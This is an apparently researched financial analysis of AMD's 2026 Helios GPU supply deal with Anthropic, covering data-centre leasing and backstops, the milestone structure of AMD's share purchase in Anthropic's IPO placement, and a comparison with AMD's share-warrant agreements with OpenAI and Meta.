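The data centres already linked to Anthropic are poor candidates for the AMD systems. Colossus 1 in Memphis is full of Nvidia processors. Anthropic is also getting space at five sites through Fluidstack, which rents computing capacity to AI developers, but those sites are for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the five sites can hold 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment in total, and Anthropic has leased more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which leaves limited room for other chips. Google has also guaranteed part of Fluidstack's rent because it benefits when customers install TPUs, so it would have little reason to guarantee the rent on a building full of AMD chips.

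The Fluidstack sites range from 168 to 430 megawatts and average 286, so a gigawatt of AMD equipment would fill three or four sites of that size. Enough power will be hard to find. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* cites a BloombergNEF estimate that American data centres need 56.1 gigawatts today, so Anthropic's first gigawatt would add almost 2% if it were all installed in the United States. BloombergNEF expects demand to reach 194 gigawatts by 2035 and supply to fall 19 gigawatts short.

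The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic will buy some chips for its own data centres and rent the rest from cloud providers and neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI processors). This is still the best evidence on ownership, but AMD and Anthropic have not confirmed it or disclosed how much of the capacity Anthropic will own and how much it will rent.

"Its own data centres" probably means buildings that Anthropic leases. Cloud companies own the data centres and GPUs on which Claude runs, as Kahn noted in October. At the Fluidstack sites, project companies own the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. The *Journal* reported that AMD might guarantee Anthropic's data-centre leases, a guarantee Anthropic would not need if it intended to own the buildings.

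There are three plausible arrangements for the racks themselves, and Anthropic could use all of them at once.

| Arrangement | Owner of the racks | Who loses if the racks quickly lose value | Evidence in this deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic buys racks and puts them in a leased building | Anthropic | Anthropic | The *Journal*'s report |
| A finance company buys racks and leases them to Anthropic | The finance company | Anthropic while it keeps paying; the lenders and any guarantor if it stops | None, but Anthropic finances TPUs this way |
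| A cloud company buys racks and rents out their capacity | The cloud company | The cloud company, once Anthropic's contract ends | The *Journal*'s report |

The choice matters because AI chips age quickly. If Anthropic buys the racks and a much better chip appears in 2029, it is left with old hardware. Renting capacity for three years would let it switch to newer chips afterwards, although the cloud company would charge more to cover the risk. Ownership also affects how indebted a company looks. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* argues that both companies wanted to keep data-centre costs off their balance sheets to show stock-market investors low future debt. That would have been a reason to rent or lease, but it is less pressing for Anthropic now that it has gone public.

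### Does Microsoft's order overlap with Anthropic's?

On 20 July, two days before the Anthropic deal, Microsoft said that it would deploy Helios "at scale" on Azure. The Energy Mag reported that Microsoft intended to use the racks for frontier-model inference, which means running the most capable finished models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, to answer users, and for other AI services.

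Morningstar suspected that this order "overlaps somewhat" with AMD's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, because both developers use Azure to host their models. For example, if Microsoft bought 300 megawatts of Helios and rented all of it to Anthropic, AMD might count that capacity towards both Microsoft's order and Anthropic's 2 gigawatts. Investors who added up the announcements would then overestimate AMD's sales by 300 megawatts.

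Comparing Anthropic's suppliers with AMD's customers makes the suspicion more plausible. Anthropic has large computing contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Kahn mentions smaller ones with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. At the July launch, AMD named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, HUMAIN, Tensorwave, Vultr and Cirrascale as Helios customers. Microsoft is the only one of Anthropic's six suppliers on that list. The timing also fits, because Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum commitment to Microsoft started in November 2026, just as AMD was increasing its deliveries.

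This evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic could sign a new contract with another company that AMD named, such as Oracle or Vultr, or rent from one that it didn't, since AMD's list ended with "and others". Microsoft could also use its racks for OpenAI's models or its own services. Even racks that run Claude may not count towards the 2 gigawatts, because Microsoft sells access to Claude to its own customers, and AMD and Anthropic have not said whether racks used for that would count as hardware that Anthropic "will deploy". Some overlap between Microsoft's racks and Anthropic's 2 gigawatts seems more likely than not, but there is no good basis for estimating its size.

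### What a lease backstop does

A company that builds a data centre for an AI developer usually borrows most of the money. It repays the loan from the tenant's rent, so lenders want to know whether the tenant will still be paying in ten years. Anthropic is hard to judge because its revenue has grown enormously but over a very short period. Lenders can refuse the loan, charge a high interest rate or ask for a more established company to guarantee the rent.

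In a lease backstop, a third party agrees to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't, but it normally pays nothing at the start. A chipmaker may be willing to take this risk because it can't sell chips to a customer that has nowhere to put them.

Broadcom has made a promise of this kind for Anthropic's TPUs, though it covers a lease of chips and not of buildings. Epoch AI describes the arrangement, which works as follows:

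1. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
2. It uses the money to buy the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, Broadcom makes up what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

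The debt is split into three tranches. Lenders in the two senior tranches, of $6 billion and $24 billion, are repaid first and have Broadcom's protection. Lenders in the $4.5 billion junior tranche are repaid last and have no protection. The table shows who would bear the loss if Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding. The sale prices are hypothetical.

| Sale price of the racks | Senior lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
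|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The full amount is unlikely to be outstanding at once, because the lenders release the money as racks arrive and Anthropic repays it over the term of the lease. Broadcom's risk therefore rises while the racks are being installed and then falls.

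The interest rates give an idea of what the backstop is worth. The larger senior tranche pays 5.75% and the junior tranche pays 8.5%, a gap of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the backstop's value, because even without it senior lenders would accept a lower rate in return for being repaid first.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly, whereas the backstop costs Broadcom money only after a default. Under a March 2026 contract that Rijo found among the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to pay later) instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter.

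Google's support for the Fluidstack sites is closer to what AMD reportedly discussed, because it covers buildings. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf is building data centres with $3.2 billion of borrowed money, and Fluidstack will rent them for an initial ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease or make a one-off payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still bear some risk, which is reflected in the debt's 7.75% interest rate. For example, Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins, so it doesn't protect them if construction runs late.

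### Did AMD agree to one?

There is no public evidence that the talks reported in July led to a backstop. Neither company has announced one, and none of the financing agreements in Rijo's list of exhibits is with AMD. This is only weak evidence against a backstop, because AMD would make that promise to a landlord or a lender, and Anthropic might not have to file the contract.

In the July release, AMD lists among the risks to its business its ability to meet "financial obligations under guarantees, leases and other commercial commitments". This is almost certainly standard wording rather than a hint about the deal, since the same phrase appears in the next day's announcement of Helios. AMD's quarterly reports are a better place to look.

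The Fluidstack sites give a rough idea of how large a backstop could be. Their developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, with individual sites ranging from about $8 billion to $13 billion. If buildings for AMD's hardware cost about the same, backstopping all the construction debt for the first gigawatt would expose AMD to about $10.6 billion, more than twice its maximum investment in Anthropic and about an eighth of the assets on its balance sheet in June. AMD might guarantee much less, since *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* mentions only "some debt" and any capacity that Anthropic rents from a cloud company would not need AMD's backstop.

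The same article reports that OpenAI may ask Nvidia for a larger guarantee, covering as much as $250 billion of debt for a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, in return for buying Nvidia's chips. That is up to $25 billion per gigawatt, but the debt may also pay for chips, so the figure is a poor guide to what AMD would have to guarantee for buildings alone.

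## How is AMD's investment of up to $5 billion structured and staged?

By 20 November 2026, AMD had invested half of the maximum $5 billion, buying 30,120,481 Anthropic shares for $2.5 billion. It paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, for about 0.23% of the company. The remaining investment of up to $2.5 billion depends on milestones for delivering and installing AMD's chips. Neither company has published the milestones. The November payment appears to be an advance on the milestone money, so AMD may owe nothing more until a large part of the hardware is in place.

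### From an open promise to milestones

AMD mentioned no condition on its investment in July, but Reuters reported that the money depends on deployment milestones. The final prospectus that Anthropic filed on 19 November supports that report. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the prospectus, says AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached specified milestones.

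A rack can be delivered months before it is deployed, because the data centre may still lack power or cooling. If a milestone depends on delivery, AMD could have to invest before the racks are running. If it depends on deployment, a delay in finishing the data centre would delay AMD's investment as well as Anthropic's computing. Zinner mentions both delivery and deployment, but the companies have not disclosed how the contract combines them, or whether racks that Anthropic rents from a cloud company count.

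AMD's commitment to invest up to $5.0 billion is part of the July hardware supply agreement, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus. This helps explain the milestones, since AMD and Anthropic could use the stages of the supply schedule to time the investment.

Anthropic has agreed to similar staging with Amazon. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an April 2026 agreement under which Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. AMD's maximum investment equals one of those instalments. Neither AMD nor Anthropic has disclosed how many instalments their own agreement has.

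### The November purchase

AMD bought its shares in a concurrent private placement, a sale of Class N stock to seven technology companies alongside the public offering. Anthropic named the seven in an amended filing on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), each company made a separate commitment, so AMD would not have had to cover the shortfall if another buyer, such as Nvidia, had failed to pay. All seven agreed to pay the public offering price, which Anthropic then expected to be $70 to $78 a share.

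On 18 November it set the price at $83, and two days later Anthropic (2026) announced that both sales had closed. Cape Fear Advisors took the details of the individual purchases from the final prospectus.

| Buyer | Amount | Class N shares | Link to an earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | Yes, an option in a 2026 financing agreement |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | Probably, an agreement to invest up to $10 billion that Nvidia disclosed in 2025 |
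| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 | Yes, the July supply agreement |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | Not stated |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | Not stated |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | Not stated |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 | Not stated |
| Total | $26.0 billion | 313,253,007 | |

The placement could close only after the public offering closed, but Anthropic could have completed the offering without the placement. If Anthropic had called off the offering, AMD would presumably have kept its July commitment on the original terms and waited for the milestones.

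AMD got no discount for buying in bulk or for being a supplier. Anthropic netted slightly more per share from AMD than from public investors, because it paid the banks $0.56122 a share on the public offering and nothing on the placement. That saved it about $17 million on AMD's shares.

### Why a higher price bought fewer shares

AMD had committed a sum of money, so the offering price determined how many shares it received:

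Shares = amount invested ÷ price per share

$2,500,000,000 ÷ $83 = 30,120,481.9

AMD received a whole number of shares, so they cost $77 less than $2.5 billion. At $74 a share, the middle of the expected range, the same money would have bought 33,783,783 shares. The final price was about 12% above that, so AMD got about 11% fewer shares.

Anthropic would receive $2.5 billion from AMD at any share price, but AMD couldn't be certain how large its stake would be. AMD gained nothing from the rise in Anthropic's value before the offering, because it didn't yet own any of the shares. Amazon's older convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, instead convert $6.2 billion of principal into a set number of shares, about 1.84 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that pricing the offering at $83 a share instead of $74 made Amazon's claim worth about $16.6 billion more.

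Investors in Anthropic's previous funding round, in May and June, paid $58.90 per share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. AMD announced its commitment only weeks after that round but paid $83 per share, 41% more. At $58.90, its $2.5 billion would have bought 42.4 million shares. It is hard to see why AMD would have paid $83 if the July contract had entitled it to the earlier price, so the contract probably did not fix a price for these shares.

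AMD's percentage depends slightly on which shares one counts.

| Shares counted | Number | AMD's stake |
|---|---|---|
| All outstanding shares, including those the underwriters bought under their option | 13.37 billion | 0.23% |
| The same, without shares held by Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 12.52 billion | 0.24% |
| Shares outstanding before that option, plus those that Anthropic may issue for staff awards, Amazon's notes and similar claims | 18.14 billion | 0.17% |

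The first row shows the usual measure. By that measure, Amazon held 14.6% after the offering, about 64 times AMD's stake, and Google held 13.4%, both before the underwriters' option.

Anthropic's public shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner. At that price, AMD's holding was worth about $2.68 billion, a paper gain of $178 million. Each $10 move in the share price changes the holding's value by about $301 million.

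### What AMD can do with Class N shares

Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public bought. If Anthropic pays a dividend or is bought by another company, each of AMD's Class N shares receives as much as each Class A share. The two classes differ in voting and conversion, according to the cover pages of Anthropic's prospectus. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none except where the law requires it.

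AMD gives up very little by having no vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and all the Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. Even with ordinary Class A shares, AMD would have had only a small fraction of 1% of the shareholder vote. It has more influence over Anthropic as a supplier of scarce processors, although Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

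A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. For example, if AMD sold a million shares to a pension fund, the fund would get a million votes, although AMD had no votes from those shares. AMD can't get the votes by moving the shares to a subsidiary. The conversion also makes the shares easier to sell, because an outside buyer gets the class that trades on Nasdaq.

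AMD still can't sell the shares as freely as someone who bought in the public offering. Anthropic did not register the placement under the Securities Act of 1933, so the shares are "restricted". Under US securities rules, an outside investor can usually resell restricted stock on the open market after six months, which would be around 20 May 2027 for AMD. AMD could sell privately to a suitable buyer before then.

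Company insiders and early investors often also agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after an offering. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the placement shares have no lock-up. AMD could therefore be free to sell its whole stake on the market a few weeks before the June deadline for Anthropic to start installing the first gigawatt. Selling so soon would be awkward for a company that called the investment "strategic". AMD may also have agreed elsewhere to hold the shares for longer, but there is no public sign of such an agreement.

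### Which milestone released the first $2.5 billion?

AMD paid half of its maximum investment in November, before deployment of the first gigawatt was due to begin, which is odd if the money depended on deployment. Anthropic wrote in the final prospectus that AMD's purchase "will satisfy a portion of its commitment" under the July agreement, but that wording does not explain the timing.

Anthropic might already have met a milestone, because it had its first Helios racks running by early November and a contract could count those as a stage of deployment. But 2 gigawatts of equipment would fill roughly 8,000 racks, and AMD seems unlikely to have promised half the money for the first few. The price also points to a different explanation, because AMD bought at the same time and on the same terms as six other companies, several of which were not supplying Anthropic with racks.

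The July contract might instead have tied one tranche to a public offering and the other to milestones. Google's agreement with Anthropic had a somewhat similar term. According to Zinner's October article, Google had an option to buy shares alongside the offering, which would reduce the further financing available from Google by up to $10 billion. Google used the option in full in November. However, the published accounts of the prospectus mention no such option for AMD, and they describe milestones as the condition for AMD's entire commitment.

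An advance payment fits the evidence best. Zinner reports that AMD's $2.5 billion counts against the commitment "on a dollar-for-dollar basis", in the words of the final prospectus. He explains that the first $2.5 billion released by the milestones is therefore already covered, and AMD has to pay only what they release above that amount. In other words:

Further payment due = money released by milestones so far − $2.5 billion

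If the result is negative, AMD owes nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the contract has five milestones, one for every 400 megawatts, and that each releases $1 billion. The table compares the original schedule with two ways of crediting the November payment.

| Hardware in place | Original schedule | Payment if the advance covers the earliest money first | Payment if the remaining half is spread evenly |
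|---|---|---|---|
| 400 megawatts | $1.0 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| 800 megawatts | $1.0 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| 1,200 megawatts | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1,600 megawatts | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2,000 megawatts | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion after the advance | $2.5 billion after the advance |

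Zinner's account supports the third column. The phrase "dollar-for-dollar" alone would also fit the fourth, since it sets how much credit AMD gets but not when. His explanation is more natural, though, because an advance normally reduces the next payment due.

If Anthropic installs less than planned, AMD will have invested more than the original schedule required. In the example, if Anthropic stopped at 400 megawatts, AMD would have invested $1 billion under that schedule. Instead, it has invested $2.5 billion and has no more to pay. AMD would not have lost the extra $1.5 billion, because it owns shares that it bought at the market price. Zinner writes that Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions that would have governed this money. There is also no public sign that Anthropic must buy the shares back if the deployment falls short.

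AMD therefore gave up some of the protection the milestones offered. Under the original schedule, it would have invested as Anthropic installed its chips. Now Anthropic keeps the first $2.5 billion even if the racks arrive late, and it may get no further investment for installing much of the first gigawatt. This is unlikely to change Anthropic's plans much, since it needs the computing power anyway and AMD's investment is much smaller than the roughly $17 billion AMD may receive for a gigawatt of hardware.

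Neither company has explained why AMD paid early. Anthropic hardly needed the money. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the placement after fees, of which AMD supplied about 2%. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after 30 September, so AMD's payment would cover about 13 days of those commitments. One guess is that AMD wanted to own shares before the price rose further. Another is that Anthropic wanted to show public investors that its suppliers were buying too.

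### What AMD may still have to pay

AMD has up to $2.5 billion left to invest. If Anthropic misses the later milestones or stops after the first gigawatt, AMD's total investment could stay at $2.5 billion. The $5 billion limit applies to the money AMD puts in, so its stake could become worth far more than $5 billion without affecting what it owes.

If the $5 billion is spread evenly across the 2 gigawatts, the November payment covers everything due for the first gigawatt, and AMD will pay more only as Anthropic installs the second. The next payment could then be a long way off, since Anthropic may not finish the first gigawatt until 2028. But the split may be uneven. AMD might have scheduled more of the money early, when Anthropic would be doing the hardest software work, or late, to reward Anthropic for completing the order.

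The price of the later shares is also undisclosed. Using the market price at each milestone would match how AMD bought the first half. The table shows what $2.5 billion would buy at four share prices, and the total stake AMD would have if it kept its existing shares and Anthropic issued no others in the meantime.

| Share price at the later purchase | New shares | AMD's total stake |
|---|---|---|
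| $50 | 50.0 million | 0.60% |
| $83 | 30.1 million | 0.45% |
| $100 | 25.0 million | 0.41% |
| $150 | 16.7 million | 0.35% |

AMD's stake would pass 1% only if the price fell below about $24. Anthropic will almost certainly issue more shares, including to Amazon and its own staff, so the real percentages would be somewhat lower.

If the contract instead fixed the price in advance, AMD could gain or lose on each purchase. If it could buy at $83 when the shares were trading at $150, AMD would get about $4.5 billion of stock for $2.5 billion, and every milestone would reward AMD as well as Anthropic. If the market price were $50, AMD would have to pay $2.5 billion for stock worth $1.5 billion. AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta do have a fixed price, but they are for AMD's own stock.

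The AMD contract might also contain terms like those in Anthropic's agreement with Google. Anthropic can choose to request further financing from Google until December 2030, and that financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. AMD's commitment may similarly have an expiry date, or Anthropic may be free to decline the money. It might well decline if it had plenty of cash and did not want to dilute its shareholders.

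### The investment in AMD's accounts

AMD can afford the whole $5 billion. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 27 June shows $5.1 billion of cash and $8.0 billion of short-term investments. The November purchase would have used about 19% of that total. AMD's continuing operations also generated $5.3 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The November purchase was still large for AMD, which spent $844 million on long-term investments in those six months, about a third of what it paid for its Anthropic shares.

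AMD's filings have so far been a poor source for the commitment. In November, Cape Fear Advisors checked 18 of Anthropic's relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts against everything those companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026. Both sides named each other in only four cases: Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic names AMD in its prospectus, so AMD presumably did not name Anthropic in its filings, if the comparison included AMD.

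AMD may have described the commitment without naming Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to "a private company" in its filings, and Broadcom's quarterly report mentions "our customer". Cape Fear Advisors found that companies tended to name Anthropic when its supply contract was large compared with their own revenue. By its figures, the contract equaled 39% of revenue or more at four companies that named Anthropic, but only about 4% at Alphabet and 2% at Microsoft, which did not. Amazon was an exception because it named Anthropic at 1.5%. An order that could bring AMD $33 billion over several years would be large by this measure, but AMD had recorded little or none of that revenue by November.

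The purchase closed in AMD's fourth quarter, which ends on 26 December 2026, so AMD's 2026 annual report will be its first full accounts to include the shares. US accounting rules generally require a company to value listed shares at their market price each quarter and include the gain or loss in its profit. The Class N shares AMD bought are not themselves listed, so it might record them at cost and adjust the figure when it sees a price for a similar share. Amazon uses both approaches for different parts of its Anthropic holding.

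If AMD values its stake at the market price, a $10 move in Anthropic's share price would change AMD's pre-tax profit by about $301 million, equal to 12% of its pre-tax profit in the second quarter. This would be separate from anything AMD earned by selling chips. Investors already have to distinguish investment gains from chip earnings, because AMD had $549 million of net gains on long-term investments in the first half of 2026, up from $36 million a year earlier.

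The annual report could also help show how AMD will price the remaining shares. A promise to buy them at their future market price has almost no value in itself, because AMD would pay what they were worth. A right to buy them at a fixed price well below the market would be valuable, and AMD might have to record it as an asset. If AMD reports no such asset while Anthropic's shares trade far above $83, it is more likely that AMD will pay the market price for the remaining shares.

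## How does the deal compare with AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta?

AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta each cover up to 6 gigawatts, three times as much as the Anthropic deal. AMD is buying shares in Anthropic, whereas it promised OpenAI and Meta up to 160 million of its own shares each, at one cent a share. At AMD's closing price on 3 November 2026, those shares would be worth about $12.9 billion for each gigawatt the customer buys. AMD's investment in Anthropic is at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and AMD gets shares in return. AMD probably offered Anthropic less because it no longer had to pay so much to win a prominent customer, but neither company has explained the difference.

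### Two agreements for 6 gigawatts

On 6 October 2025, AMD announced a 6-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI covering several generations of Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2025). The first gigawatt consists of MI450 Series GPUs, the generation Anthropic will also use, and OpenAI was due to start deploying it in the second half of 2026. Jean Hu expected the agreement to bring in "tens of billions of dollars in revenue".

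Most of OpenAI's 6 gigawatts appear to be optional. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file after important events, OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt. AMD disclosed no obligation to buy the other five. OpenAI can buy the GPUs itself or through approved third parties, so a cloud company could buy racks and rent them to OpenAI.

AMD and Meta announced a very similar agreement on 24 February 2026. It covers up to 6 gigawatts over several generations of chips, with shipments for the first gigawatt due to begin in the second half of 2026 (AMD, 2026). Here too, Meta is committed to buying only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026). The deal amended a purchase agreement the two companies had signed in May 2023, so Meta was already an established customer.

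The main technical difference is that Meta's first gigawatt will use a custom GPU, which AMD based on the MI450 architecture and tuned for Meta's workloads, while OpenAI and Anthropic are taking the standard MI455X. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the purchase as "efficient inference compute", which suggests the chip is meant mainly for running trained models. Meta also helped AMD develop the Helios rack and agreed to be a lead customer for AMD's next two generations of server CPUs.

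The Meta deal's value is less clear than its size. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, cites Reuters as saying that Meta could buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years. For 6 gigawatts, that is $10 billion per gigawatt, which seems low compared with Hu's "significant double digit billions". Meta may not expect to buy all 6 gigawatts in those five years.

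These filings make it more likely that Anthropic has also committed to buying its first gigawatt, since AMD obtained that commitment from both OpenAI and Meta. Much more is public about the warrants than about the Anthropic investment, partly because the warrants involved AMD issuing its own stock. US companies generally have to report large unregistered issues of their shares, but that rule doesn't apply when they buy shares in another company.

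### How the warrants vest

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. Companies often set that price near or above the market price, so the holder profits only if the shares rise. AMD set it at $0.01 a share for both OpenAI and Meta, so each could buy all 160 million shares in its warrant for $1.6 million. Each warrant is therefore close to a gift of shares with conditions attached.

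A customer has to get through four steps to receive any shares:

1. It buys enough GPUs. The first tranche vests once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt to OpenAI, or shipped it to Meta. Later tranches vest as the customer's purchases rise towards 6 gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price meets a target. The targets rise with each stage and reach $600 for the final tranche. OpenAI's warrant also has "stock performance thresholds", which AMD has not explained.
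3. The customer meets certain technical and commercial conditions. Until then it cannot use the part of the warrant that has vested.
4. It exercises the warrant, either by paying one cent a share or by giving up a few of the shares.

AMD redacted the vesting schedule and exercise conditions in its filed copy of OpenAI's warrant, so the number and sizes of the tranches and the price targets below $600 are unknown.

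Suppose each warrant has six equal tranches of about 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt. Once OpenAI had taken the first gigawatt of chips and met the other conditions, it could pay $267,000 for shares worth $12.9 billion at $484 each. If it then stopped buying chips, it would never receive the other 133 million shares. If it bought all 6 gigawatts but AMD's shares never reached $600, it would miss only the final tranche, provided the earlier price targets had been met.

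The warrant includes a formula for exercising without cash:

Shares received = shares exercised × (market price − exercise price) ÷ market price

At a market price of $484, OpenAI would give up about 3,300 of the 160 million shares instead of paying the $1.6 million total exercise price. It would receive the remaining 159,996,694, so the exercise price hardly matters.

OpenAI's warrant expires on 5 October 2030 and Meta's on 23 February 2031. Any unvested shares, meaning those the customer cannot yet claim, lapse on those dates. OpenAI would also lose its unvested shares if AMD ended the supply agreement early for cause, which would usually mean a serious breach by OpenAI.

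With deployments starting in late 2026, OpenAI would have to buy about 1.5 gigawatts a year and Meta about 1.4 to reach 6 gigawatts each by these dates. Together they would need nearly 3 gigawatts a year, roughly what AMD plans to deploy for all its customers in 2027. AMD would have to expand well beyond its 2027 output for both warrants to vest in full while it also supplied Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

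The $600 target looked remote in 2025, but AMD's shares had passed it by early October 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. That did not entitle Meta to its shares, because it had not bought the 6 gigawatts. The price has since fallen back below $500. AMD has not disclosed whether passing $600 briefly is enough, or whether the price must stay above $600 for a certain period or be above it when the customer reaches its purchase milestone.

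### Where each deployment stands

OpenAI and Meta both have Helios racks running, but neither appears close to completing its first gigawatt. AMD wrote in its third-quarter report that none of the warrant shares had vested by 26 September, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD expects to tell investors more during 2027 about when it will start issuing shares, Colliander reports.

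The clearest public evidence of OpenAI's progress is a contract with TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD's GPUs. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of dedicated MI455X capacity for six years, at several sites in the United States. TensorWave expects to switch on the first part in the first half of 2027 and finish by early 2028.

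This contract covers almost half a gigawatt under OpenAI's agreement with AMD. If it is part of the first gigawatt, OpenAI may not have that gigawatt fully running until 2028, unless it is building faster elsewhere. OpenAI's first tranche could vest somewhat earlier, because the milestone depends on AMD delivering the GPUs.

The contract is a public example of the kind of rental that the *Wall Street Journal* reported for part of Anthropic's capacity. TensorWave's timetable closely matches Anthropic's, so AMD will have to supply racks to both in the first half of 2027.

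AMD said on 27 October that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them, according to Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*. Lisa Su's phrase "now running at Meta", from the same release, might suggest a later stage. AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future". EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026) reports that AMD gave neither a date for it nor the number of systems installed.

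Anthropic's deployment was due to begin about half a year after OpenAI's and Meta's, but its first racks came online at about the same time as theirs.

### The three deals side by side

| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 6 October 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Gigawatts | 6 | Up to 6 | Up to 2 |
| Purchase known to be binding | First gigawatt | First gigawatt | None announced |
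| Chip generations | Several, starting with the MI450 Series | Several, starting with a custom MI450-based GPU | MI450 Series only |
| First deployment due | From the second half of 2026 | Shipments from the second half of 2026 | From the first half of 2027 |
| Form of equity | Warrant at $0.01 a share | Warrant at $0.01 a share | Purchase of shares |
| Who receives whose stock | OpenAI receives AMD's | Meta receives AMD's | AMD receives Anthropic's |
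| Conditions | GPU purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial conditions | GPU purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial conditions | Delivery and deployment milestones, though AMD paid the first half in November 2026 |
| Maximum value | 160 million shares, worth $77.4 billion at $484 each | 160 million shares, worth $77.4 billion at $484 each | $5 billion |
| End date | Warrant expires 5 October 2030 | Warrant expires 23 February 2031 | None announced |

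AMD promised OpenAI and Meta its own shares, so the dollar value of what they could receive rises with AMD's share price and has no maximum. Its promised investment in Anthropic is limited to $5 billion.

OpenAI and Meta can use newer GPUs for their later gigawatts. These GPUs will probably do more work for the same power and may cost more. Anthropic's announced deal covers one generation of chips, so its hardware may be cheaper per gigawatt, on average, than theirs.

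### The value of the equity per gigawatt

The value of a fully vested warrant, for each gigawatt bought, is:

Value per gigawatt = 160 million × (AMD's share price − $0.01) ÷ 6

International Business Times gives AMD's closing price on 3 November 2026 as about $484. At that price, the shares covered by one warrant would be worth $77.4 billion, or $12.9 billion per gigawatt. AMD's maximum investment in Anthropic, $5 billion for 2 gigawatts, is $2.5 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth as much.

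The result depends heavily on AMD's share price. In the most recent valuation, *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) put each warrant's shares at roughly $72.6 billion on 24 November, which implies a share price of about $454.

| AMD's share price | One fully vested warrant | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| About $220, in October 2025 | $35 billion | $5.8 billion |
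| About $454, on 24 November 2026 | $72.6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| About $484, on 3 November 2026 | $77.4 billion | $12.9 billion |
| $600, the final target | $96.0 billion | $16.0 billion |

The October 2025 row is the best guide to what AMD thought it was offering OpenAI. Even then, the shares were worth more than twice as much per gigawatt as the $2.5 billion AMD later agreed to invest in Anthropic. The rest of the gap comes from the rise in AMD's share price, which AMD could not count on.

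These are also maximum values, because a warrant that may never vest in full is worth less today than the shares it covers. If OpenAI stops after two gigawatts, it will receive only part of the 160 million shares, and AMD's redactions make it impossible to calculate how many.

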